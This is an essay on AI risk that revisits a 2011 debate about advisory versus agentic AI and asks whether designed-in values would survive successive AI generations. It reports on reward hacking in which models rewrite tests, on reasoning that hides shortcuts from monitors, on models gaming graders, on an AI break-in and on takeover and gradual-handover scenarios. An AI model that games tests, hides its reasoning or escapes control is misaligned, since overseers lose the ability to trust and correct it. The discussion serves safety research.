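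In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) recalls Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954. Its designers had chosen every part of the bomb but still misjudged what it would do. They expected 6 megatons and got 15. They thought that only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would add to the explosion, but the other kind turned into tritium, which fuelled it further. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation.

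Nielsen also gives an example of physicists getting it right. In 1946 they investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion would ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end nearly all life, and concluded that it wouldn't. People survived the disastrous mistake about lithium and could learn from it, but a mistake about nitrogen would have left hardly anyone to learn. Anyone who wants to build a good bomb is in the same position as those physicists, because the answer has to be right before the first trial. But the physicists had a theory of nuclear reactions to calculate with, and AI researchers have nothing comparable. Nate Soares, who with Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a 2025 book on the danger, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that AIs are "grown rather than crafted", and that their makers have very little ability to make them care about good things.

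### The 2011 exchange

On 10 May 2011 Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype, argued by phone with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic. Tallinn defended the Singularity Institute's work, while Karnofsky and Amodei doubted it was useful. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published an edited version of the call with their emails from the next six weeks.

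Tallinn thought the institute's most important contribution was pointing out the problem. He also wanted it to build tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut an AI down if it began to behave unexpectedly. Karnofsky said this was like trying to design Facebook before the internet. Tallinn replied that he put the chance of people dying in an AI disaster in double digits, so he thought like someone with a terminal disease. Even if it was too early to build such tools, he thought doing nothing was much worse.

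Karnofsky's main objection was that early work would prove moot. He expected that in any field, including the study of intelligence, people working with computers would surpass unaided humans before computers could do so alone. Long before a fully general AI arrived, someone would therefore have tools that could quickly redo the institute's work and improve on it. He later gave the example of a "philosopher AI" that was superhuman only at philosophy. The institute's work would also be moot if somebody first used a narrower AI to take control of the world. Amodei added that a company such as Google or Facebook might change everyone's idea of what intelligent systems are like.

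Tallinn accepted that all this could happen, but the work might also turn out to matter. Given the stakes, he felt as if they were trying to defuse a bomb.

Amodei thought this image assumed far too much. There might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what they imagined, and the actions they associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. He found terms like "friendly AI" so vague that they would probably not apply to what happened. Karnofsky was willing to suppose there was a bomb, but he thought none of them knew enough about bombs to come up with ideas that would help a bomb squad, if one arrived. He thought they should work on other important problems.

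Tallinn answered that intelligence was clearly explosive, because human intelligence had disrupted the whole planet in 100,000 years. He therefore put the burden of proof on those who said the work couldn't be useful. He also thought every form of hard takeoff was dangerous, because people could not steer or reverse it once it began.

This is a good reason to care about the problem, but it doesn't answer Karnofsky. A patient with a terminal disease has good reason to look for a cure, but gains nothing from a treatment chosen at random.

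### A machine that only gives advice

In the emails, Karnofsky described an AI that would work like Google Maps and so might not be a bomb. The user states a goal, and the program predicts the result of each possible action, scores the results and reports the best action. It doesn't carry the action out, just as Google Maps doesn't drive the car. He thought most software already worked this way, and that the first general AI probably would too.

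Tallinn saw three possibilities. If the program couldn't work out how to improve itself, it was no more powerful than its makers, and there was no takeoff. If it could improve itself and did, the explosion he feared would follow. If it could but didn't, the situation was unstable, because anyone could add a simple "master" program that repeatedly queried it for the best action and then took that action. In his example, the query was what to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere.

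Karnofsky agreed that such a machine would be enormously dangerous, but he was more worried about its owner. A greedy owner would use it to design superweapons and wouldn't bother with research on friendly AI. A well-meaning owner who accepted checks on their power could use the machine safely without that research. He also doubted that anyone could be confident enough that an AI would stay friendly after rewriting itself beyond recognition, however carefully they had checked the design.

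Tallinn then restated Karnofsky's position as a chain of claims. The first general AI would be an adviser, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to create another kind of AI. He gave the chain less than a 10 per cent chance, and probably less than 1 per cent. Karnofsky replied that anyone can make a prediction look unlikely by dividing it into enough parts, and that the case for the institute's work also needed many doubtful things to be true. Karnofsky is right. Three claims that each have a 90 per cent chance, given the ones before, have a 73 per cent chance of all being true, so the number of claims matters less than how likely each one is.

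Karnofsky added that the adviser was only his picture of how a general AI would arrive. He thought it more likely that narrower AI would make the institute's work moot first. He also saw a very strong possibility that they had the whole framework wrong and that the conversation would seem silly in 50 years. He still had doubts at a meeting in October 2013. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records him saying that he and Amodei often agreed that MIRI's strategy was bad, though he admitted that he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why.

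### Fifteen years later

The arrival date of general AI doesn't help decide who was right, because Tallinn saw at least a 10 per cent chance of general AI within two decades and Karnofsky found that reasonable.

Tallinn was right about how people would use AI. The first popular chatbots were close to Karnofsky's adviser: they answered questions and left the rest to the user. Companies then turned them into agents by letting them act on their own answers, much as Tallinn's master program would. Karnofsky had written that connecting Google Maps to a car was neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person, but Tesla later sold a button that does roughly that. He also expected people to let AI act only when they were very confident it was safe. The break-in at Hugging Face by two of OpenAI's models counts against that. Tallinn also predicted that AI developers would use early versions of their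 machines as programmers.

Karnofsky was wrong about how AI would learn. He thought its makers would probably have to understand and formalize general intelligence first, because learning by trial and error would require a perfect simulation of the world. Engineers instead trained neural networks on huge amounts of text, without such a theory. But he also expected people and machines to work together for a long time before machines could manage alone, and so far he has been right about that.

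Amodei's doubts have held up best. In 2011 the institute was working on decision theory for a program that rewrites its own source code. Current models don't do that, and their weights stay fixed after training. Companies did change how people thought about intelligent systems, as Amodei had suggested they might. Tallinn had thought this unlikely, except perhaps at Google, and had looked to neuroscientists and AI start-ups instead.

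There is also some evidence for Amodei's fear that defusing the bomb could set it off. Nielsen argues that the methods companies use to make models do what users want also make them easier to sell, which speeds up AI. A company would want such methods even if it had no interest in superintelligence, to avoid failures like Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which quickly learned racial slurs from Twitter users in 2016. Amodei's own company, Anthropic, is an awkward example. It presents itself as focused on safety, and METR estimates that its models have been improving about twice as fast as before. That doesn't prove that safety research caused the speed-up, and other companies might have moved just as fast without Anthropic.

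Whether early work has become moot depends on how long good research tools exist before superintelligence arrives. If the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff guessed at applied to safety research, a team could redo everything it had done since 2011 in about 15 months. Karnofsky would be right if people had those 15 months and spent them on safety. With only one month, they could redo about a year of the earlier work. The tools also have to be good at the relevant research, and nothing like Karnofsky's philosopher AI exists yet.

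Khatchadourian reports that Bostrom used a different image for the same problem. If a giant bulldozer will arrive tomorrow, there is little point in digging a big hole with a shovel today, but it may be worth putting up a sign so that the bulldozer digs in the right place. Bostrom was talking about philosophy, but the image also fits Tallinn's view that the institute's main contribution was to point out the problem. That contribution still matters when better tools arrive if it affects who uses them and what for.

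The AI researcher Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, thought it was too early even for that. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. The danger might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he didn't know how to work on it productively. A reader of *Superintelligence 29* found this somewhat reasonable for technical work, but pointed out that overpopulation on Mars would be easy to see coming, while the point at which safety research becomes possible might not be obvious and might come too late.

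### Many makers, many chances

A bomb goes off once, but AI companies build a series of models and can change each one based on what they learned from the last. Suppose that ten generations of AI lead to superintelligence and that each has a 10 per cent chance of a dangerous flaw. If nobody can correct the flaws, the chance that at least one causes harm is 65 per cent. If people catch nine out of ten flaws in time, the chance falls to just under 10 per cent. This benefit disappears if the later models are good enough at hiding their flaws.

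AI also has many makers. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes a 2015 interview in which Sam Altman was asked whether giving AI to everyone would also empower "Dr. Evil". He answered that most people are good and that together they can contain the bad ones. Chalmers similarly argues that existing AI+ systems may be able to stop a later one.

Bostrom's children with their triggers and Altman's good majority both involve many makers, but they lead to opposite conclusions because they differ on whether a single failure is enough to destroy everyone. If it is, each additional maker adds to the danger, but more makers may add to safety if the rest can contain the failure.

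Nielsen fears that containment will be hard, because starting a fire is much easier than defending against one. He compares building a powerful AI that stays aligned to making matches that can't cause fires. Societies deal with fire by changing what surrounds the match, through building materials, alarms and fire codes, and in 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on this. In his view a civilization has to solve the alignment problem over and over, so one good bomb would not be enough. A believer in the good bomb can reply that the first superintelligence, unlike a match, might be able to protect people from all the later ones, and then getting that one right might be enough.

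An irreversible handover of power is like a bomb in that it can't be undone, even if it takes decades. Suppose a country lets AI run its power grid, then its courts and then its army. At first it could take back any of them. Later it can't, because nobody remembers how to do the work or because the AI is able to refuse. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* argues that by the time superintelligence has emerged, it will probably be too late to act because humans will no longer be in control. People could also pass their last chance to change course without noticing, since a gradual handover, unlike a bomb, has no countdown or explosion.

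The machines' character at the handover, when people can no longer correct them, matters more than the character of the first advanced AI. This gives people more time than the comparison with a bomb suggests, because they can study every generation up to that point. But they can only study how machines behave while people can still correct them, and a machine that behaves well then might not do so afterwards.

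## Whether values designed in at the start would last

The hope of making the first advanced AI a good bomb depends on an argument with three steps:

1. People can give the first advanced AI systems good values.
2. Those systems will pass their values on to the systems they build, which will do the same, all the way to superintelligence.
3. What a superintelligence values will largely determine what happens, so the outcome will be good.

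In his 2010 paper, Chalmers describes how values might pass from people to a superintelligence. If people value scientific progress, they have reason to build machines that value it too. Those machines will naturally build successors that share the value, and a superintelligence that values science should produce a great deal of it. Chalmers thinks any of these steps could fail. He uses "values" broadly, for goals, desires and preferences, and admits that very advanced machines may be too strange for such words to fit.

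### Choosing the first values

Emulating or enhancing a human brain may be the simplest way to get a machine with human values. Chalmers calls the result human-based AI and distinguishes it from every other kind. An emulation should begin with the same basic values as the person it copies, but differences could develop. Someone who values self-preservation might, as an emulation, come to care more about emulations than about people with bodies, and the gap would widen if the makers ran many copies or adjusted them afterwards. Chalmers points out that although human values have many faults, we understand those faults well. This is only partly reassuring, because we learned about them from people who live among equals, and nobody has observed them in someone who thinks a thousand times faster than everyone else.

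AI companies have taken the other route, so they have to decide what their machines should value. Chalmers suggests human survival and well-being, obedience to human commands, and many of the things people care about, such as peace and justice. A designer could make a machine value the fulfilment of human values, whatever they are, but it could then succeed by changing our values into ones that are easier to fulfil. The designer could instead make it value the same things we do, but it could then compete with us for them. If it cared about owning land as much as people do, for example, it would want the land.

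Leaving out a value is also dangerous. Chalmers thinks that if a machine valued science but was neutral about human existence, we couldn't expect to survive in the long run. In their 2009 conversation, Yudkowsky and Aaronson discussed the standard example, an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips. It could turn people into paper clips without hating them, because they are made of matter it can use. Yudkowsky added that few possible minds would care about paper clips in particular, but that most would have values we would find uninteresting, without even an alien kind of beauty.

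Yudkowsky's programme for avoiding this is called Friendly AI, where "friendly" is a technical term meaning that the AI reliably benefits people. He wanted designers to build in friendliness from the start, while allowing for their own mistakes and for a machine that keeps learning. In the most ambitious version, provably friendly AI, the designers would have a mathematical proof that the machine and every machine it builds will always keep certain benign values. Such a proof would settle the first two steps of the argument together. Chalmers thought it optimistic to expect people to reach advanced AI this way, but considered it an ideal worth aiming for.

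In his review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2015) recalls Yudkowsky's attempts to design a machine that would stay friendly to humans. Yudkowsky had to say clearly what "friendly to humans" means, and then make the machine keep that goal while it improved itself in ways nobody could follow. When he led the founding of the Singularity Institute in 2000, the people around it seemed to think he might solve this any day, but over the years he became more and more impressed by how hard it was. By 2015 the institute had hired young mathematicians who were proving theorems inspired by his ideas. Goertzel found the work interesting but wrote that none of the theorems had practical implications yet.

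Saying what people want is hard because any short description leaves a lot out, and each correction rules out only one bad solution. Bostrom imagines giving a machine the goal of making us smile, which it achieves by paralysing our faces into permanent grins. If we forbid it to interfere with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If we ask it to make us happy instead, it puts electrodes in our pleasure centres.

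Yudkowsky's answer was to describe the goal indirectly, by having the machine work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wish we were. Michael Vassar, who also worked at the Singularity Institute, said in a 2009 interview that the machine should value whatever humans value, and would almost certainly have to study human brains to learn what that is. This replaces an endless list with a single instruction, but the designers still have to say whose wishes count, how to combine conflicting ones, and what "knew more" includes. A mistake in any of these choices would affect everything the machine does.

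Goertzel thinks examples like the permanent grin apply only to machines that maximize an explicit score. A machine that learned by dealing with people could absorb what they mean, though it might also learn the wrong lessons. He has turned out to be largely right about machines understanding what people mean. Any current chatbot can explain why a person who wants to smile more doesn't want paralysed muscles, but a machine can describe what people want without working towards it.

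### Values that come from training

The values of a current AI model are the tendencies that come out of its training, first on text and then through rewards for some kinds of output. Nobody writes them as code. Chalmers expected learning systems to be harder to control because their designers can choose the starting state, the learning method and the rewards, but can't set the result directly.

Different tendencies can earn the same reward in training. Suppose a company rewards a model whenever a program it writes passes a set of tests. The model can pass by solving the problem, or it can rewrite the tests so that anything passes. Researchers call the second approach reward hacking, and training strengthens it as much as honest work if the grader doesn't detect it.

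Reward hacking may also affect the rest of a model's behaviour. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on real programming tasks went on to misbehave elsewhere, for example by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious people. Sid Black and colleagues repeated the experiment with openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). Their models learned to cheat consistently, but the wider misbehaviour appeared in only some tests. So designers can't assume that a model which learns to cheat on some tasks will behave well on others.

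One way to check for this is to read what a model writes while it works through a problem. Developers have good reason to want this writing to be honest. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) describes a tentative industry consensus that readable reasoning is worth preserving. The company's safety team thinks its work helped bring about that consensus.

But training can make this reasoning less honest. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Explicit mentions of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

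Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google estimated the effect by analysing an existing small run that wasn't part of any production model. During the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common. If this means 26 per cent more shortcuts, then every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was becoming more honest. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

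Google gives the result as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Avoiding that penalty may not be enough. Black and colleagues used a different, common penalty that discourages a model from drifting too far from its earlier behavior. Their model still learned to cheat, while its reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the test for it didn't exist.

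More encouragingly, Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If the testers judged the finished work, this suggests that companies can train the habit out. If they relied on the models' reasoning, the Google result is a reason to be careful.

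Companies can still influence how their models behave, and most of the time the models do what people want. But the argument depends on giving a machine values that will remain good when it is much more capable and nobody can correct it. Companies can't always tell an honest model from one that is hiding something, so they don't know whether a model has such values.

### Why a machine might keep its goals

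The argument for the second step is that a machine with a goal has a reason to keep it. In the 2009 interview, Vassar said an AI that wants ice cream will never decide it wants chocolate instead, however intelligent it becomes.

Suppose a machine whose goal is to make ice cream is considering whether to rewrite itself. If it keeps that goal, it will make a million tubs of ice cream, and if it switches to chocolate, it will make a million bars of chocolate and no ice cream. Judged by its current goal, the second plan is worth nothing. The same reasoning applies when it designs a successor, since a successor built to make chocolate will not make ice cream. Greater intelligence would only help the machine recognize this more clearly. Vassar therefore thought that a change of goals could never count as an improvement and had to be an accident or a compromise.

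The reasoning applies to any goal, including a bad one. Vassar's interviewer suggested that the machine might decide that the best way to make ice cream was out of human brains, and Vassar agreed. If its makers have left something out of its goals, the machine will preserve the omission as carefully as everything else. So the stronger the argument that a machine would keep its original goals, the more important it is to get those goals right at the start.

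Vassar also limited his claim to a single AI, rather than an economy or an ecosystem of them, with no randomness involved and not made from a human. These are large exceptions. Many companies build AI in competition with each other, and training starts from random numbers and involves chance throughout. The last exception also excludes Chalmers's human-based AI. An emulated person may be the best source of good values, but people often change their minds about what they want, and an emulation presumably would too.

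Current models may not have goals in Vassar's sense. His machine has one aim and compares every plan with it, whereas a trained model has a mixture of tendencies that can conflict and depend on the situation. The model may not protect these tendencies when it helps to build the next one, which makes it easier both to correct bad tendencies and to lose good ones.

### How the chain could break

Even a machine that tries to pass its values on can make a mistake. Chalmers notes that creating or enhancing a system can always have unforeseen consequences. A hundredfold rise takes 49 generations at 10 per cent each. If each generation has a 99 per cent chance of passing its values on intact, the chance that they survive all 49 is 61 per cent. To raise that to 90 per cent, each generation would need about a 99.8 per cent chance.

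The argument that small errors in machines' values would build up over generations assumes that nobody corrects them. If each generation could check its successor against a good record of the original values, the errors wouldn't build up. But that record would have to be better than anything people can write down now, and a machine whose values had already changed might not use it.

Chalmers also suggests giving the first advanced systems a strong aversion to creating further systems. People could then study one generation before allowing the next, which might start with the same aversion. He calls this a "cautious intelligence explosion" and says it is far from foolproof, but it would at least give people some control over the early stages.

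Competition works against taking care over a successor's values. Chalmers gives the example of a crisis in which a machine can save the world only by creating a powerful successor immediately, with no time to get the successor's values right. Even a machine that strongly valued passing on its own values might take the risk.

Goertzel argues more generally that, after many rounds of machines building their successors, the most powerful machines would tend to come from lines that were free to change their goals. Suppose one machine may build any successor it can think of, while a rival may only build successors that share its goals. The first has more designs to choose from, so it should usually end up with a more powerful successor. If 20 out of 100 possible designs keep the old goals, and power has nothing to do with goals, there is an 80 per cent chance that the best design is one the rival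 can't use.

The size of this disadvantage depends on how hard it is to put old goals into a new design. If a machine can copy them across, it can choose from all 100 designs and the disadvantage disappears. A machine that is far enough ahead can also accept a slightly worse successor. Goertzel doesn't think a simple contest between powerful machines is very likely. He uses the example against Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who expect almost any advanced AI to protect its goals and its own existence, because doing so helps with nearly any other goal it might have. Goertzel suspects them of projecting human concerns onto machines.

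Caution also takes time. Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a machine somewhat more intelligent than people that would stop anyone from building more advanced AI until we understood the risks. Chalmers replied that a nanny is much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so by the time it is ready, somebody will probably have an ordinary AI that is one level more intelligent. Any developers who stop to check their machine's values would have the same problem, unless they are well ahead or everyone else stops too.

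The chain could also break if the successors are built by a different method. Chalmers expects machines to keep inventing better methods as they become more intelligent, rather than reach superintelligence by a single one. This helps his argument for an intelligence explosion, because progress need not stop when one method reaches its limit. But it also makes values less likely to last. A way of installing values in a neural network may be useless in whatever replaces neural networks, so the problem might have to be solved again with every change of method.

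A well-meaning machine might find it as hard as we do to give the right values to the machines it builds. Its own values would be spread across billions of adjustable numbers, and it might be no better than its makers at reading them. To pass them on by training, it would have to reward its successor for good behaviour and hope for the right result. It could be much better at this than people, which is one reason for interest in having AI do safety research, but skill at designing capable machines doesn't guarantee skill at passing on values.

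At present, a company decides what its next AI model should be like, and the current model's tendencies reach the new one only through the data it writes, the code it contributes and the answers it grades. People therefore have a chance to correct bad values at every generation, and the new model's values depend on the company's values as well as the current model's.

### Genes and people

Genes built human brains, which is the one case of a simple process producing something far more intelligent than itself. People have argued about whether this should make AI designers hopeful.

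Aaronson thought values designed in at the start might last. At a workshop in the Azores in 2009, he and others tried to develop their own theory of Friendly AI. They suggested building an AI that has the same relationship to us as we have to our genes. Genes are far simpler than people, but they still influence us enormously, even when we understand exactly how. However intelligent people are, they keep wanting food and sex. In the same way, an AI might conclude that humans are a waste of its time and still find that helping them feels too good to give up.

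Yudkowsky called the genes a "paradigm case of loss of control". Natural selection favours genes that make more copies of themselves, but people have no built-in wish to copy their DNA. He said that he and other transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond human biology, would happily abandon their DNA if they could keep their emotions and values. He considered the way genes built the human brain an example of how not to build a friendly AI.

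Aaronson replied that people want many things that have nothing to do with spreading their genes, such as higher mathematics. Yudkowsky answered with a comparison between mathematics and ice cream by his friend Marcello Herreshoff. Ice cream contains more sugar, salt and fat than anything our ancestors could find, so it appeals strongly to tastes that evolved for other foods. Mathematics appeals in the same way to people who enjoy abstract thinking. Both desires grew out of traits the genes had built, in an environment where those genes had never been tested.

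Aaronson is right that a stupid process can leave a deep and lasting mark on an intelligent one, but Yudkowsky is also right that the mark may not produce the result the process was selecting for. An AI whose makers had this much influence might always have something recognizably human about it. For example, it might want company and fill the universe with imitations of conversation, which isn't what anybody meant by good values.

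Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that people would abandon their DNA if they could, but nobody has done so yet and many might refuse. The strongest reply on behalf of designers is that people can look ahead, run tests and fix a design before they use it, whereas genes change only in response to what has already happened. Yudkowsky agreed that designers were in a better position, saying that they build an AI's machinery while parents can only work with the machinery a child is born with.

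Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with an old television story in which the heroes find an abandoned alien spaceship that could pass straight through asteroids. They pull out the lever that controlled this and take it back to their own ship, where it works too. He thinks people make the same mistake when they plan to appeal to an AI's sense of duty, because the appeal only works if somebody has built that sense into the AI.

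This was a fair criticism of the joke about guilt, but the development of AI has since made the genes example more relevant. Yudkowsky asked Aaronson why designers who could add one stable value to a machine couldn't control all the others as well. With current models, nobody adds values one at a time. Companies reward behaviour and keep whatever produces it, much as natural selection does, and this can produce unintended preferences, as natural selection did with the human taste for ice cream. Companies have more foresight than genes and can test their models, though only while people can still correct them.

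### Whether intelligence improves values

If greater intelligence brings better values, some changes to the values designed in at the start would be improvements rather than failures, and the first designers' choices would matter less.

Chalmers traces this disagreement to two eighteenth-century philosophers. For David Hume, reason doesn't determine what anyone ultimately wants, so a system could have any values, however rational it was. For Immanuel Kant, some values are more rational than others, and a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant is right, and intelligence brings rationality with it, then an intelligence explosion would also be an explosion in morality. Chalmers leans toward Hume's view, though he isn't certain.

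| | If Hume is right | If Kant is right |
|---|---|---|
| Good starting values | They can last, if nothing breaks the chain | Later machines may replace them with better ones |
| Bad starting values | They can last just as well | Later machines may correct them |
| What designers should avoid | Trusting the machine to become good by itself | Fixing its values so firmly that it can't improve them |

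Even if Kant is right that rationality leads to morality, more intelligent machines might not be more moral. Chalmers notes that intelligence and rationality may not go together, and that Kant may have had in mind a kind of rationality that already includes morality. A machine could be very good at designing chips without being rational in that sense. Values might also depend on intelligence in some way unrelated to morality, in which case later machines would reject our values without adopting better ones.

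A perfectly moral machine might also do things we would hate. Chalmers mentions the possibility that replacing humans with more intelligent and complex beings would be bad for us but good from a neutral point of view. If so, a perfectly moral machine might replace us, and people who want humanity to survive can't assume that making machines moral would ensure it.

Goertzel makes a different argument against the Humean view. Bostrom's version of that view, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Goertzel objects to the words "in principle". He points out that the laws of thermodynamics allow a person's head to rearrange itself into a three-headed robot chicken, but nobody worries about that. For him, what matters is which goals go with which kinds of mind in practice. He thinks some kinds of intelligence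 may be very bad at pursuing some kinds of goal, and that there may be no single best way to rank minds by level.

This limits what follows from the thesis but doesn't refute it. If nearly any combination of intelligence and values is possible, designers can't rely on intelligence alone to produce good values, but that doesn't make bad values likely. Goertzel thinks people at the Singularity Institute often drew that conclusion by arguing that a "random mind" would almost certainly not care about humans. The machines we build will not be random, because people will design and teach them, and their descendants will develop from that starting point.

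His reply works well against the idea of a random mind, but it doesn't show where the starting point leads. Goertzel tends to agree that an AI with human-friendly goals, if free to modify itself, will probably stop pursuing them eventually. But he doesn't think this would probably lead to the end of humanity.

Current models provide a little evidence for Hume's view. At the start of Google's training run, the model mentioned almost nine out of ten of its shortcuts in its reasoning and took them anyway. So a system can accurately describe what is wrong with an action and be no less likely to do it. A Kantian can correctly reply that such a model is nowhere near fully rational, and no experiment on today's machines could settle the question for a superintelligence.

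Designers who can't decide between the two views should mostly act as if Hume is right. Working hard on good values wastes some effort if Kant is right, but if designers leave morality to the machine and Hume is right, bad values will stay bad. Someone who gives Kant a 30 per cent chance and skips the work is accepting a 70 per cent chance that nothing will correct the result. The exception is making values impossible to revise (the last row of the table), because designers then also lose the chance to correct an ordinary mistake.

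### Whether good values are enough

The third step seems the safest, since a superintelligence would have great power to bring about whatever it valued. But its values would have to be complete as well as good, and other machines with different values might be nearly as powerful. A machine with good values can also be wrong about the facts, as the designers of Castle Bravo were.

Hanson thinks it matters more for machines to obey the law than to share our values. People already live among others who want different things. Each generation also gives way peacefully to a younger one with new ideas, through contracts, savings and property. He would handle machines the same way, with older generations paying younger ones to keep certain loyalties.

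Chalmers thinks that if machines are much more powerful than people, people may not have enough to offer them to make cooperation better than ignoring people, and the machines may have little reason to respect human law. Whether they respect it will depend on what they value, so Hanson's plan needs designers to get at least some values right. It may need fewer than Friendly AI does, because a machine could respect contracts without caring about everything people care about.

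Goertzel thinks that even indifferent machines might leave us alone, perhaps by going somewhere we can't detect. We can predict this no better than ants can predict whether settlers on a new continent will destroy their colony. Chalmers compares Hanson's plan to one human society invading another, where the existing inhabitants have often found that the newcomers had little interest in following their laws.

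## What can usefully be prepared in advance

Anyone preparing for an intelligence explosion has to separate the problems that people must deal with beforehand from those they can leave to superintelligence or to the AI systems that come just before it. Hanson hopes that contracts and property rights will keep the peace between people and machines. For that to work, people have to set them up before the machines are strong enough to ignore them. A cure for a rare disease, by contrast, can wait, because later AI will probably find one much faster than people could today.

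The philosopher Will MacAskill and his Forethought colleague Fin Moorhouse think people are leaving too much for later. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue against the view that alignment is the only problem worth working on now. People who hold that view reason that a misaligned superintelligence will take over no matter what else we do, while an aligned one will solve our other problems.

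### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century of technological progress, measured at the recent pace, in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into one decade. In this timeline, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had only a day to decide, they would have chosen a much riskier course.

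Faster technological progress is harder to manage because people don't speed up along with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century in which technology advances normally but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Their forecast starts when AI does as much research as all human researchers combined, which they think will probably happen within two decades. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. They estimate that AI's research effort grows about 25-fold a year, because each year companies have 2.5 times as much computing power for running models and get about ten times as much work from the same amount of computing power. They calculate that making a century of progress in a decade takes a 600-fold rise in total research effort, which they raise to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their cautious scenario,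 AI's research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over ten years. So the forecast doesn't depend on software that keeps improving itself faster and faster, which they consider about as likely as not.

The allowance for experiments may be far too small. If thinking and experiments are strong complements, even unlimited thinking might only double research effort until somebody builds more laboratories. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the average pace can be very high even if some fields stand still, since mathematics and computer science need few experiments. That is true of the average, but new weapons and spacecraft come from fields that do need laboratories and factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to speed up those fields too, though that would take longer. Still, a parliament would find it hard to keep up with even three times the usual pace.

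### Problems besides AI takeover

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for the decisions people would have to make in such a decade. AI takeover is one of these challenges, but they spend little time on it because others have written about it at length.

Another risk is that a person uses AI to seize power. Dictators today depend on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse an order or change sides. A dictator whose army and civil service consisted of obedient machines wouldn't have this weakness. Alignment makes the problem worse if it means the machines reliably do what their owner wants.

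Machines could also make a regime last, because people can copy an AI's values exactly and store them, whereas human supporters die or lose faith. Two countries could even build machines to enforce a treaty forever, then be unable to end it if both came to regret it.

Preparation could also cover the interests of AIs themselves. Nobody knows how to tell whether an AI is conscious, and companies will have reasons to train their AIs to give whichever answer suits the company. If some AIs deserve rights, existing rules may not work for them. For example, giving each copy of an AI one vote would let whichever AI copied itself fastest decide elections.

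Space may matter a great deal for the balance of power, even though it sounds like the most remote item on the list. The Earth catches only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. A country or company that was first to capture the rest could dominate everyone else without attacking anyone, turning a short technological lead into a permanent one.

### What cannot wait

Some preparation can wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that there is little point in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it much better, and they would also leave most work on nanotechnology for later. This is close to Karnofsky's 2011 objection that better tools would make early work moot. But MacAskill and Moorhouse give three reasons for not deferring everything.

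Some challenges arrive before the AI that could solve them. Suppose that in 2030 a president can buy police drones that obey any order, and that in 2032 a superintelligence arrives that could design excellent checks on presidential power. If the president has used the drones to seize control by then, he will control the superintelligence too, and nobody else will be able to ask it for those checks. MacAskill and Moorhouse think human power grabs are likely to come before any AI takeover, because AI can seize power more easily with help from people who already have some.

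Other challenges will arise late but can only be dealt with early. The best example is a deal between the United States and China to share the benefits of superintelligence, whichever of them builds it first. Suppose one country has a 20 per cent chance of winning the race and the other has 80 per cent, and each values resources by their square root, so that four times as much is only twice as good. If they agree beforehand to split everything 20 to 80, the weaker country gets a value of 0.45 for certain instead of a 20 per cent chance of 1, and the stronger gets 0.89 for certain instead of an 80 per cent chance of 1. Both are better off with the deal, but they have to make it before the race is over, because after that the winner can only lose by sharing.

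MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making the winner keep its promise is very hard, though they hope AI could help. The deal also appeals only to countries that would rather have a safe share than gamble. A government gains nothing by signing if it is sure it will win, or if it values a fifth of the world exactly a fifth as much as the whole.

Opportunities to prepare can also close because institutions are slow. A treaty can take years to negotiate, and whoever holds office when superintelligence arrives will probably have been elected or appointed well before. The last major space treaty has been in force for almost 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected governments to make new agreements by about 2027, so rules written now could still apply during an intelligence explosion.

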